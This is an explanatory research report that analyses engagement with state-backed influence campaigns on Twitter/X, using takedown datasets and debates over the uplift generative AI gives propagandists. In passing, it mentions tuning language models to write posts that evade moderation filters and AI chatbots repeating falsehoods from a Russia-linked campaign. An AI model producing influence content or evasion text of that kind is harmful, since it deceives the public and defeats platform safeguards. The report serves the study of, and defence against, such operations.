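# Does engagement with state influence campaigns depend on content or volume, and what does that say about the uplift from generative AI?

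## What is being measured and why it is disputed

A state influence campaign is a coordinated effort by a government, or by people working for one, to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. Many researchers call this an influence operation or an information operation. The public may be foreign or domestic and the message may be true or false, but concealment separates such a campaign from open propaganda. Social media platforms have removed many thousands of accounts that they linked to these campaigns and have released some of the posts, which researchers use to study why audiences responded to some and ignored the rest. The reason might be what the posts said, how many there were, or who was already listening. The question matters more now that generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, has made posts easier to write. How much that software helps a propagandist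 depends on which of these factors mattered.

A Russian campaign that researchers call Storm-1516 shows the general pattern. For *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interviewed Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who direct Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub and have long followed the campaign. Its operators invent a story, post it online and use social media influencers to spread it in communities that want it to be true, until ordinary users repeat it without knowing where it came from. Between 2023 and 2025, the operators spread false stories that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxuries including a villa in Egypt and a Bugatti, and that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery in New York.

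When a platform concludes that a group of accounts belongs to a campaign, it suspends them and may release their details and posts to researchers as a takedown dataset. Twitter, now X, began publishing these datasets in October 2018, and *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023) draws on 23 campaigns with 84,262 accounts and roughly 120 million tweets. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) describes a single release from June 2020 with 7,340 accounts and nearly 37 million tweets, which Twitter attributed to Turkey's ruling party, the AKP. Domestic targets are common. *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media* (2024) counts 116 state-linked campaigns among 196 that Meta acted against, and only 38 of the 116 crossed a border. Takedown datasets include only what the platform caught, and the attribution to a state is the platform's judgement.

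### Engagement, reach, persuasion and political effect

Engagement means the visible reactions to a post, such as likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Reach is the number of people who saw the post. Persuasion is a change in what those people think, and political effect is a change in later events, such as a vote, a protest or a government decision. Takedown datasets can show engagement but rarely show reach, which usually only the platform has data on, and they contain no direct evidence of persuasion or political effect.

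The best-studied case shows how much these quantities can differ. Before the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) cites Twitter's count of 288 million views of this content in two and a half months, against 1.4 million likes, retweets, replies and other direct interactions. That is about one interaction for every 200 views. Inferring reach from engagement requires assuming such a ratio, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio on another platform or for another type of post. The Twitter ratio is itself rough, because the company later added to its list of Russian accounts without updating the number of views.

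Inferring persuasion from engagement requires a stronger assumption, that the people who reacted did not already agree. Eady and colleagues linked the survey answers of 1,496 US Twitter users to the posts in their timelines. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents, so the campaign appeared mostly in the timelines of people who already leaned its way. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The study was observational, and users may not have read every post in their timelines, so it could have missed a small effect. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that millions of views, or a million reactions, amount to influence over an election.

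Campaigns can also have political effects without much persuasion. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in 2016, the same Russian organisation used Facebook to call a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. People came, and neither event would have taken place without the campaign. Some campaigns don't need engagement at all. *Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) discusses the tens of thousands of posts that Chinese-linked accounts published under the hashtag #GenocideGames before the 2022 Beijing Olympics. Activists had been using the hashtag to discuss the treatment of the Uyghurs, and the unrelated posts, whether or not anyone liked them, made the activists' messages harder to find.

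For Storm-1516, the Clemson researchers measured a different outcome, a story's share of the conversation. Almost nobody had used the word "Cartier" in connection with Zelenskyy before the fabricated story appeared, so they could compare the fraction of X posts about him that contained the word before and after. Across 11 stories, the fabricated story made up on average about 8 per cent of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after its release, Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix. The aim of such a campaign may be to change the subject, and this measure comes closer to capturing that. A keyword count does not by itself separate believers from people who repeat the story to mock or debunk it, though the researchers also read a large sample of the posts as a check.

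Goldstein and colleagues call engagement metrics "inadequate proxy measures of social influence", and the evidence above supports them. Engagement is still the usual starting point because it is available for nearly every public post, in roughly the same form across campaigns. Low engagement is more informative than high engagement, which doesn't show whether posts persuaded anyone. Most of the exposure that Eady and colleagues recorded came through retweets by ordinary accounts that people followed, so a campaign of that type loses its main way of reaching people if nobody retweets its posts.

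### The accounting identity

Total engagement has two factors:

total external engagement = number of posts × mean external engagement per post

The word "external" excludes reactions from accounts that the campaign itself runs or pays for. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, the researcher Renée DiResta describes how political actors use fake accounts to like and share state-sponsored content, making a position seem more popular than it is. Those likes and shares are part of the campaign's effort, and counting them as a response would make a campaign look more successful the more fake accounts it had.

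The equation holds by arithmetic for every campaign, so it cannot show what causes what. It is useful because it separates the number of posts from the mean response per post, which people tend to conflate when they say that a campaign "got a lot of engagement". The operator chooses the number of posts, within the limits of staff and accounts. The mean response per post depends on at least four things: the size of the audience positioned to see the account's posts (usually approximated by its followers), the content, the timing, and the platform's ranking system, which decides whose feeds the post enters. Three further quantities follow from the equation.

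The **content effect** is the change in engagement caused by changing a post's text or image while account, audience, timing and platform stay the same. It isolates one of the four influences on the second factor. Comparing a campaign's popular and unpopular posts does not measure this effect, because the popular posts may have come from accounts with more followers. Showing that a machine can imitate a good post does not measure it either. Goldstein and colleagues compare the most-retweeted post of a Russian-backed campaign run from Ghana with a tweet that a language model wrote for the same link, and the two are of similar quality. But the generated tweet has no engagement figure, so the comparison is evidence only that the two posts are similar.

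The **volume elasticity** is the percentage change in total external engagement when the number of posts rises by one per cent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a campaign publishes 1,000 posts in a month and strangers react 3,000 times, a mean of three per post. The next month it publishes 2,000. If the added posts do as well as the old ones, the total doubles to 6,000 and the elasticity is 1. If the same followers spread the same attention over twice as many posts, the total stays at 3,000, the mean drops to 1.5 and the elasticity is 0. An elasticity of 0.5 would give about 4,240. In symbols, with *E* for total engagement, *N* for the number of posts and *m* for the mean per post,

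elasticity = d ln *E* / d ln *N* = 1 + d ln *m* / d ln *N*

so everything turns on how quickly the mean falls as volume grows. The elasticity could exceed 1 if a burst of posts pushed a hashtag onto a trending list, and it could be negative if heavy posting led the platform to demote or suspend the accounts.

Theory gives a weak reason to expect a value below 1. Linvill and Warren model a campaign as a firm that buys two inputs, quantity and quality, to make an idea more or less prominent. They assume that both inputs have diminishing returns and that the returns to quantity fall faster. In the model, an operator who wants a little influence should therefore use cheap bots and recycled text, and one who wants a lot should move towards original media and human-edited content. They list AI-generated posts among the possible inputs. But the diminishing returns are an assumption, and the model's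 outcome is the prominence of an idea, which is not the same as a count of likes.

**Uplift** is the difference between what a campaign achieves with generative AI and what the same campaign would have achieved without it. For engagement this is *N*₁*m*₁ − *N*₀*m*₀, where subscript 1 marks the campaign with AI and subscript 0 the campaign without. Nobody observes both pairs of values for the same campaign, so uplift has to be estimated rather than counted.

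### Where generative AI could enter

AI could make each post cheaper, increase the number of posts, and increase the response each post draws. The last two directly change the factors in the identity. A lower cost changes neither factor unless the operator uses the savings to produce more posts or more engaging ones.

Goldstein and colleagues work out when a language model saves money at all. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L*ₕ the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *L*ᵣ the number of generated posts a person can review in an hour, *p* the fraction of generated posts good enough to use, and *c* the cost of generating one. A human-written post costs *w*/*L*ₕ. To get one usable machine-written post, the operator must generate and review 1/*p* of them on average, at a cost of (*c* + *w*/*L*ᵣ)/*p*. When the campaign uses an existing model, *c* is close to nothing next to wages, and the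 machine is cheaper whenever

*L*ᵣ/*L*ₕ > 1/*p*

If one generated post in five is usable, reviewing generated posts saves time as long as a reviewer can read more than five in the time it takes to write one. This is easy, and already was with the models of 2022.

The saving matters more when writing took a larger share of the budget. If writing takes a tenth of a campaign's spending (an invented figure), making it free lets the operator buy about 11 per cent more of everything else, including the accounts, advertisements and influencers that distribute the posts. If writing takes half, the operator can double spending on everything else.

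### The forecast and the bottleneck argument

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published a forecast of how language models could change influence campaigns, organised around actors, behaviour and content. On actors, they expected falling costs to draw in more propagandists and to favour firms that run campaigns for hire. On behaviour, they expected larger campaigns, cheaper testing of messages across platforms, and new tactics such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time. On content, they expected more credible and persuasive messages from operators who do not know the target's language or culture well, and less of the copy-and-pasted text by which investigators often discover a campaign. They called the forecast "inherently speculative", but had high confidence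 that language models would be useful to such campaigns.

Their case is strongest on what had been holding campaigns back. They name resources, message quality and ease of detection, and a language model plausibly helps with all three. Detection is the most interesting of these because it connects writing to distribution, since an account that escapes suspension for longer has more time to collect followers. The claim about quality had early experimental support. In a study they cite, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, and on others there was no detectable difference. This supports substitution, because the model could do the students' work at about their level, but it does not show that machine-written messages draw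 more response than human ones, which a rise in the second factor would require.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the opposing case later in 2023, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*. They accept that AI makes disinformation much cheaper to produce and may improve a foreign operator's cultural fluency. But they argue that getting a falsehood into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and that generative AI does not lower that cost. In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, their summary of the essay, they write that "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it".

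Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which caused a brief panic and moved the stock market. The picture was poor, with fence bars that melted into one another, and a doctored photograph or an old picture of a bombing would have worked too. They argue that it spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark and looked like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it. But this was a single hoax by an unknown author, not a state campaign, and they give no figures for the two costs they compare. The Russian campaign of 2016 offers better support. Eady and colleagues report that one per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 per cent of the Russian content in users' timelines. Nearly all the other accounts reached almost nobody, and more text would not obviously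 have helped them.

Some critics doubt that AI leaves distribution unchanged. *Disinformation with LLMs*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, raises the possibility that operators could tune a language model to write text that evades moderation filters. It grants that large platforms also check network addresses and account behaviour, which better prose does not disguise. Chatbots are a newer route that bypasses the social media feed. In November 2026 Jessica Brandt reported, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas. People who saw the claim in a chatbot's answer left no like or repost, so the identity does not cover that kind of reach.

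The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. The forecast was mainly about who would run campaigns and how, while Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about whether those campaigns would succeed. Both can be right if propagandists come to use AI routinely and audiences keep ignoring most of what they publish. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) describe a similar pattern in the campaigns they reviewed for the research firm Graphika. DiResta, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast, still treats the effect on public opinion as an open question in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026).

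### Which measurements would favour which view

A large effect of content on engagement would support the forecast of uplift from generative AI, provided that AI improves the features of a post that audiences respond to. A language model can help a foreign operator if audiences respond to posts that read as if a native speaker wrote them, but better prose will add little if what draws them is a leaked document or an eyewitness video.

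A volume elasticity near 1 would also favour the forecast, but only if the cost of writing had been limiting volume. For some campaigns it had not. The Turkish dataset ends in April 2020, before the release of GPT-3, and its 6,270 active accounts had published about 5,900 tweets each. The count does not show how many of those tweets were original, but an operator who could publish that many with people and simple automation did not lack posts.

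If both quantities are small, and audience size explains most of the difference between posts that spread and posts that do not, the bottleneck argument is stronger. The forecast about actors would still stand, because the identity describes a single campaign and cheaper production may lead to more campaigns.

Every version of the test measures the effect of content with the audience held fixed, but over months an account's content helps determine how large its audience becomes. The few Russian accounts that reached most users in 2016 had to attract their followers somehow, and ordinary people chose to retweet them. So even if content has a small effect in a comparison of single posts, it could matter more over the life of an account. Follower counts, which look like a measure of distribution, may partly reflect the success of earlier posts.

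## Choosing takedown data and judging who was behind it

Estimating a content effect or a volume elasticity requires individual posts, with dates, engagement counts and the follower counts of the accounts that published them. Nearly all the takedown data that comes close to this is from Twitter, which released it between October 2018 and October 2022. Meta has reported on many more campaigns, but its reports describe networks of accounts without providing their posts in bulk.

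### What the datasets contain

By December 2021, Twitter had published 37 datasets from 17 countries, with more than 200 million tweets and nine terabytes of media, and was adding 3,465 accounts from eight more operations. Researchers received each account's profile and its tweet history since the account's creation, including the name of the app that sent each tweet, according to *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026). The Russian files hold only public tweets that nobody had deleted, so anything the operators took down themselves is missing, according to *Russian trolls speaking Russian* (2020). *Information Operations in Turkey* explains that the public files also used codes in place of the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, though researchers could apply for the originals.

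In 2022 Twitter began releasing data through the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, a programme for outside researchers. *Visual Identities in Troll Farms* (Bastos, 2025) lists 21 consortium datasets from August and October 2022, with about 19,400 accounts. The archive and the consortium together cover 115,474 accounts and 57 campaigns, but only 40,407 of those accounts came with detailed profile information and a link to a profile picture.

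The last release came on 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought Twitter. It covered six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three of which Twitter connected to China and three to Iran. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that outside researchers found no likes on 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets (84 per cent), while the most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. A single average would have hidden how unevenly engagement was distributed.

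Researchers often pool these releases, and the pools differ more than their descriptions suggest. In *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations*, Shafin and Ahmed (2025) analyse 56,359,247 posts by 42,405 accounts from 18 countries and regions, drawn from the archive for 2018 to 2021. They scored the posts with Google's Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is, and had to leave out languages it does not support. Their data include 475,261 Turkish posts, about 1 per cent of the nearly 37 million tweets in the Turkish release. Saudi and Venezuelan accounts wrote 57 per cent of the pooled posts, so an overall average mostly describes those two countries' campaigns.

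The pool also has fewer Russian accounts than many readers would expect. It has 1,470, while Bastos lists 3,613 in the first Internet Research Agency release alone. The 2023 study of 23 campaigns, *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, has 1,741 Russian accounts. The later Russian releases in Bastos's list total 1,743, which suggests that the 2023 study left out the first release entirely. Neither pool provides much evidence about the Internet Research Agency campaign, the best known in the archive.

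Meta's reports are better for learning who runs campaigns than for measuring how audiences respond. *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an independent index, covers 214 operations in 71 reports from April 2018 to the end of 2025, and records each operation's country of origin, target, responsible organisation, tactics and confirmed advertising spending. The reports can also contain leads to other platforms. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* follows up a November 2023 report in which Meta named 90 accounts on X, as well as 42 web domains belonging to Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates news sites. None of this information can be used to compare individual posts.

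In October 2026 Pote and colleagues reported that Twitter's data were no longer available from the company. Much of what remains is in copies that researchers saved. The most convenient public version, from *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024), is on Zenodo, an open research repository. It contains 26 of the campaigns, along with posts by ordinary accounts. The researchers removed every column that the two sets of posts did not share. The published fields include the text, time and follower count, but not likes or repost totals. A newcomer studying engagement therefore needs one of the older copies.

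### How platforms attribute accounts

Platforms have information that they leave out of takedown datasets, including what DiResta lists as IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. Two accounts that log in from the same device probably share an operator, and an IP address gives a rough location for the connection. Investigators can use such overlaps to link one suspicious account to a group, then look for evidence that ties the group to an organisation. In a June 2019 post, Twitter warned outsiders against attempting this with public information alone, arguing that an account's stated location, its posting rate and the accounts it follows are not enough to attribute it to a state.

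Even the private signals often show where a network operates but not who directs it. An office in China might house a government unit, a contractor with a government client, or a marketing firm with some other client, and their logins could look the same. Twitter's wording reflected this. In January 2019 it described 2,617 accounts that it believed "may have origins in Iran", which describes only location. Five months later it described another 4,779 as "associated with — or directly backed by" the Iranian government, which covers different degrees of control. Some datasets in the archive do not concern a national government. Twitter tied one set of 130 accounts to Esquerra Republicana de Catalunya, a Catalan pro-independence party.

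Commercial services make it harder to infer who ran a campaign, because unrelated customers leave the same traces. Pote and colleagues found 48 apps with names that began with "erased", followed by digits, in 12 campaigns. Accounts in the Turkish, Iranian, Russian, Chinese, Cuban and Venezuelan datasets, among others, had all posted through the same one. The researchers think somebody rented the apps out as a service, but they could not confirm this because the apps no longer exist. Any popular tool with many ordinary customers might also leave a similar pattern. In either case, finding the same tool in two campaigns is weak evidence that the same employer was behind both.

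Doubt about who directed a campaign hardly matters for some purposes. People who don't know who runs an account can't respond to who pays for it, so the effect of content, measured on a contractor's posts, is informative even if the client is unknown. Attribution is essential when a study compares states or draws conclusions about state campaigns in general.

### Four sources of error

Takedown data cover only the campaigns that a platform caught, and Twitter released only those that it could tie to a state. A thousand accounts that post the same sentence are easier to find than five careful ones. If the careful accounts also attract more engagement, the data understate how much engagement campaigns get. The data could also overstate it, since a popular account attracts journalists and investigators as well as followers. Nobody can tell from these data which effect is larger, because they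 contain nothing about the missing campaigns.

Takedown data also depends on how much effort the platform puts into finding and removing accounts. Stanford's researchers found that by mid-February 2024, X had removed four of the 90 accounts that Meta had named in November. It suspended 81 more about 12 days after the *Washington Post* reported that they were still there. The accounts attracted very little engagement, and they weren't subtle, since twelve of them had posted almost the same tweet. If X had stopped looking altogether, its data would have missed this unsuccessful campaign, and the average engagement for the remaining campaigns would have been too high.

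Platforms also assign accounts to the wrong state. In February 2019, for example, Twitter removed 228 accounts from its Internet Research Agency dataset after concluding that a different network, in Venezuela, had run them. Bloomberg News' *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019) reports that the accounts had mostly appeared in mid-2017 and had created a surge that seemed much larger than the Russian agency's activity during the 2016 election. The Senate Intelligence Committee displayed the surge at a hearing. Bloomberg itself had reported that copied stories from one partisan website made up as much as 95 per cent of the agency's English-language activity on Twitter in October 2017. The surge disappeared when Twitter corrected the data. Twitter officials said that the Venezuelan and Russian accounts had several things in common, including the same obscure broadband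 phone provider.

The 228 accounts were only about 6 per cent of the first Russian release, but anyone who had used the 2017 surge to estimate a volume elasticity would have been comparing two operators. The direction of the error depends on which accounts are misattributed. Prolific accounts that nobody reads raise a state's volume and lower its mean engagement per post, so volume appears to matter less than it did, whereas popular accounts raise the mean. Bloomberg gives no engagement figures for the 228, so the size of the distortion is unknown. A study that pools all the states without comparing them avoids this problem.

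Twitter released whole timelines, so when an account was bought or repurposed, the dataset can include years of posts by an earlier owner who had nothing to do with the campaign. Seckin and colleagues give the example of a hijacked account, and one of their Chinese datasets spans 12 years. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) found that many accounts in the archive were probably repurposed or purchased, and that their older tweets were mostly spam or advertising. Old spam that nobody liked inflates the campaign's apparent volume and lowers its apparent engagement per post. A popular earlier owner would raise the apparent engagement and follower count.

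Inherited followers can also distort measures of engagement. Those who followed the account for football or celebrity news may ignore its new political posts, which lowers engagement per follower and makes audience size look less important than it is. If they do respond, the campaign appears to have built an audience that it actually bought.

ASPI's remedy was to keep only the tweets from the 90 days before each account's last tweet. Its analysts read samples from the last 90, 180 and 365 days, and the shortest period had the highest share of relevant political tweets. An even shorter period left too few tweets to analyse. ASPI acknowledges that the rule does not remove advertising that an account published alongside its political posts. The rule also discards data that engagement studies need. If an account spent three years on a campaign, only the final three months are kept, and the period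 in which it gained its followers is lost. A more careful rule would be to find a break in each account's history, such as a change of language, name or subject, and keep everything after it.

The last error comes from campaign accounts missing from the dataset. An analyst who subtracts internal amplification can subtract only the accounts on the list, so the missing ones count as real audience and always inflate the estimate of external engagement. Stanford's researchers found 21 further accounts on X that appeared to belong to the Chinese network Meta had named. The possible omission is much larger for Turkey. *Information Operations in Turkey* describes 7,973 suspected campaign accounts that were still live on Twitter, more than the 7,340 the company had removed, though Twitter had not confirmed the researchers' suspicions.

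Sometimes the platform knows about the accounts missing from a data release. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, recalls that in 2020 Twitter described a Chinese operation with 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 more that amplified them. Bastos's list of releases shows only the 23,750. To anyone working from the released files, a like from one of the other 150,000 would appear to come from outside the operation.

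A count of likes doesn't identify the accounts behind it, so better analysis of the same files cannot fully determine who engaged with the posts. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026), which covers 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns, attributes most of the reach of the campaigns' top posts to accounts outside their control. It does not establish how many of those accounts were ordinary users and how many were coordinated accounts that went undetected.

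### Comparing campaigns with ordinary accounts

Many ordinary tweets get no likes, so the 84 per cent of midterm tweets without one does not by itself show that the campaign failed. To judge the figure, a researcher needs to know how often tweets from similar ordinary accounts, on the same subject and in the same week, also got none. Posts that do well need the same comparison, to show how much of the response any similar account would have received. Political posts from all kinds of people attract more attention than usual on election night, so a campaign that posts heavily then will appear to have found a winning message.

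Seckin and colleagues built theirs from hashtags. For each campaign, they collected every hashtag its accounts had used and searched Twitter for other accounts that had used the same hashtag on the same date. They then took up to 100 posts from that date by each of these other accounts, whatever the subject. Across the 26 campaigns, this produced more than 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts.

The comparison accounts match the campaigns only loosely. In the median campaign, they covered 31 per cent of the campaign's hashtags and 44 per cent of its active dates. Campaign accounts that never used hashtags have no real counterpart. Popular hashtags bring in unusually active users and some spammers, whose coordinated posting is then counted as ordinary behaviour. The campaign timelines run for years, while a comparison account may contribute only a few days.

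*Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024) instead drew its ordinary accounts from a 1 per cent random sample of each day's public tweets. That sample represents Twitter as a whole better, but is a worse match for a campaign about, say, Hong Kong. The free version of the interface the researchers used to collect tweets closed during their project, so a new study would struggle to build either kind of comparison group for the old campaigns.

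Researchers mainly used these groups to study detection, which means telling campaign accounts from real ones. Engagement studies need a closer match, because accounts that share a topic may have 50 followers or 50,000. At a minimum, the comparison account should have a similar number of followers, a similar age and the same language, and the researcher should compare replies with replies and original posts with original posts. However, matching on followers removes from the estimate any effect content had on engagement by attracting those followers.

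### The dispute over coordination between states

A disagreement between two research groups shows how much the choice of comparison group can affect a result. The 2023 study claimed that thirteen states had coordinated their campaigns on Twitter, and that the joint activity attracted more engagement than the campaigns' ordinary activity. If this were right, a campaign could raise its engagement by coordinating with another state, without improving its content.

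The researchers looked for retweets, replies, mentions and quotes between accounts that Twitter had attributed to different states. They assumed that everything these accounts did was part of a campaign and that every interaction between two states' accounts was coordinated. The first assumption fails for repurposed accounts, and the second is most of what the study set out to show. The interactions were also rare, adding up by the study's counts to 36,139 among roughly 120 million tweets, or about 3 in every 10,000.

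The engagement result is weaker than the summary suggests. The researchers compared posts that interacted with another state's accounts with posts that interacted with accounts in the same campaign. Cross-state posts had more likes on average in seven of the 11 states with enough data, and the difference was statistically significant in five. They had fewer in Russia, Iran and Serbia. The largest difference in likes was in Venezuela, where cross-state posts averaged ten times as many, but that was still only 0.40 per post compared with 0.04. The differences in replies were larger. In Indonesia, for example, cross-state posts averaged 0.56 replies, compared with 0.07 for posts within the campaign.

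The choice of baseline also helped, because accounts in the same campaign that talk to one another can be expected to attract little notice. When the researchers instead used posts that interacted with accounts outside any known campaign as the baseline, those posts generally had more likes and retweets, though fewer replies. They point out that the like and retweet counts come from the original post, which may belong to a news outlet with a large following. Neither baseline consists of posts by ordinary users.

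Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, tested the coordination claim again with the comparison accounts that Seckin and colleagues had collected. They gave each account a score for its interest in another state's campaign:

score = (*S* / *T*) × (*S* / *P*)

Here *S* is the number of times the account retweeted or replied to the other campaign, *T* is the account's total number of retweets and replies, and *P* is the number of original posts by the other campaign. Suppose an account makes 100 retweets and replies, 10 of them to a campaign with 50 original posts. Its score is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. If the campaign had published 5,000 original posts, the score would be 0.0002. The score is lower for larger campaigns because a busy account is likely to come across a very large one by accident.

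The researchers then tested whether campaign accounts tended to score higher than ordinary accounts discussing the same topics. They ran similar tests on five kinds of resemblance: sharing the same tweets, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags, retweeting the same source within seconds, and writing similar text. None of the 197 tests found a statistically significant difference. The accounts attributed to Qatar and those attributed to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked connected in the raw totals, but the *p*-values for that pair were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least that large almost half the time.

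Lee (2025), in *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations*, quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying the analysis demonstrates that "no country or state is coordinating with other states". The test cannot support so broad a claim. The comparison data left out six of the original thirteen countries (Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Turkey, Indonesia, Honduras and Uganda) and included only 890 Chinese accounts, compared with 31,119 in the 2023 study. The test also compares whole groups, so it could miss a few accounts that cooperated among hundreds that did not. The re-examination does cover the two pairs that the 2023 study presented as its main cases, Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran, and found no significant sign of coordination in either.

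Pantè and colleagues did not retest engagement. The 2023 averages still describe those posts, but there is no longer good reason to attribute them to cooperation between governments. Attempts to gain followers could also explain them. The hashtags that crossed between states included #openfollow and #siguemeytesigo (Spanish for "follow me and I'll follow you"). People use such tags to collect followers from anywhere, so accounts from several campaigns could have met through them and received a few extra likes and replies without anyone arranging it. Testing this would require engagement data from ordinary accounts that used the same tags.

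### X's announcement of August 2026

Under Musk, X stopped releasing data of this kind, and in late August 2026 it made what DiResta calls its first public takedown in years. Nitzberg (2026) reported in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* that the company had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Of these, 200 had posted about US policy on AI and energy, on subjects including electricity prices, strain on the grid and the profits of data-centre companies. According to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026), X wrote that these posts "could manipulate a legitimate debate", which describes a possible effect rather than an observed one.

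X did not disclose how much engagement the 200 accounts received or what the other 199,800 were doing. DiResta also asks whether the 200 were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation. The answer determines whether to count 200 accounts or all 200,000, of which one in a thousand touched on data centres. The word "suspected" leaves open who directed the network. DiResta thinks it is probably one that OpenAI described in June and linked to a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, but X did not name an operator.

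The only evidence on engagement comes from outside X. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, reconstructed some of the activity, and *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the bots Linvill examined had no engagement. That fits the 2022 midterm networks and DiResta's experience of earlier Chinese campaigns. But the reconstruction is partial, and a few successful posts outside it could have drawn far more engagement than all the rest. Without the full list of accounts and posts, nobody outside X can calculate the campaign's volume or its mean engagement per post.

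## Counting engagement from outside the campaign, platform by platform

Outside researchers had the accounts and posts for the six networks aimed at the 2022 US midterms. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) describes each network using files from Twitter. Twitter labelled the networks linked to China "APAC" and those linked to Iran "MENA".

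| Network | Accounts | Tweets | Published engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-China (APAC3) | 1,872 | 310,043 | No total |
| Mostly conservative personas (APAC2) | 22 | 255,604 | 486,189 likes, 199,667 retweets |
| EvenPolitics (MENA1) | 37 | 109,410 | No total |
| Follow Back Resistance (MENA2) | 16 | 24,579 | 1,359,772 likes, 324,258 retweets |
| 10Votes (MENA3) | 5 | 5,832 | 612 engagements for the main account's best tweet |
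| Florida anti-Rubio (APAC1) | 3 | 396 | 78 likes for the best tweet |

Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 had no likes, so the median is zero and 16 per cent had at least one. The mean for all six networks is higher, at least 2.6 likes per tweet, because APAC2 and MENA2 alone had 1,845,961 likes.

The median describes a typical tweet, and the share describes how often anyone responded. Only the mean appears in the accounting identity, and here it depends on very few accounts. MENA2 published 3.5 per cent of the tweets but had nearly three times as many likes as APAC2. One of its accounts, @AliciaSmith987, had 24,319 followers and several dozen tweets with more than 5,000 engagements each. The most successful tweet in the six networks had 31,303 engagements. An operator who used AI to write more typical tweets would mostly add tweets that got no engagement. But if every extra tweet were another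 chance at a hit, the mean would be a better measure of the operator's gain.

### Separating original posts from reposts

These raw figures mix original tweets with retweets, but a like on a retweet goes to the original. Some data files record zero likes for a retweet, and others copy the original's totals. *From Attention to Dialogue* (2026), a study of posts by legislators, had only the original's retweet count for each retweet and could not fully separate the retweet's engagement from the original's. *An influencer-based approach to understanding radical right viral tweets* (2021) left retweets out of its main model because their engagement probably depended mostly on the original author.

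The midterm files appear to record zero likes for every retweet. APAC2's accounts retweeted Donald Trump Jr. 2,741 times. If those retweets had carried the original tweets' likes, the network's total would allow an average of at most 177 each, which is implausibly few for someone with millions of followers. Many of the 592,333 tweets without likes may therefore be retweets, which could not have had any.

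If every retweet counts as a zero and retweets made up more than about 68 per cent of the files, then more than half of the original tweets had at least one like. DiResta and colleagues don't give the overall share of retweets, but 68 per cent is plausible. One APAC2 account made more than 300 retweets a day for about two months. Among the older campaigns that Pote and colleagues studied, one group of Iranian accounts had retweet shares of 62 to 68 per cent. In *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign* (2023), only 29.4 per cent of the Russian agency's tweets were original. By contrast, 97 per cent of the main EvenPolitics account's tweets were original. The 84 per cent figure is therefore correct for all tweets, but it can't be used as the failure rate for the tweets the operators wrote themselves.

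Recent figures from X have the same problem. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the US contractor Two Six Technologies, examined inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts. According to VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human*, the typical account got one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts, while about 15 successful pro-Russian accounts a year averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post. But in 2026, 72 per cent of the successful accounts' posts were original, compared with 10 per cent across the wider group. If the averages count reposts as posts without engagement, that difference alone would create a sevenfold gap. The actual gap is at least fiftyfold, so reposting cannot explain all of it.

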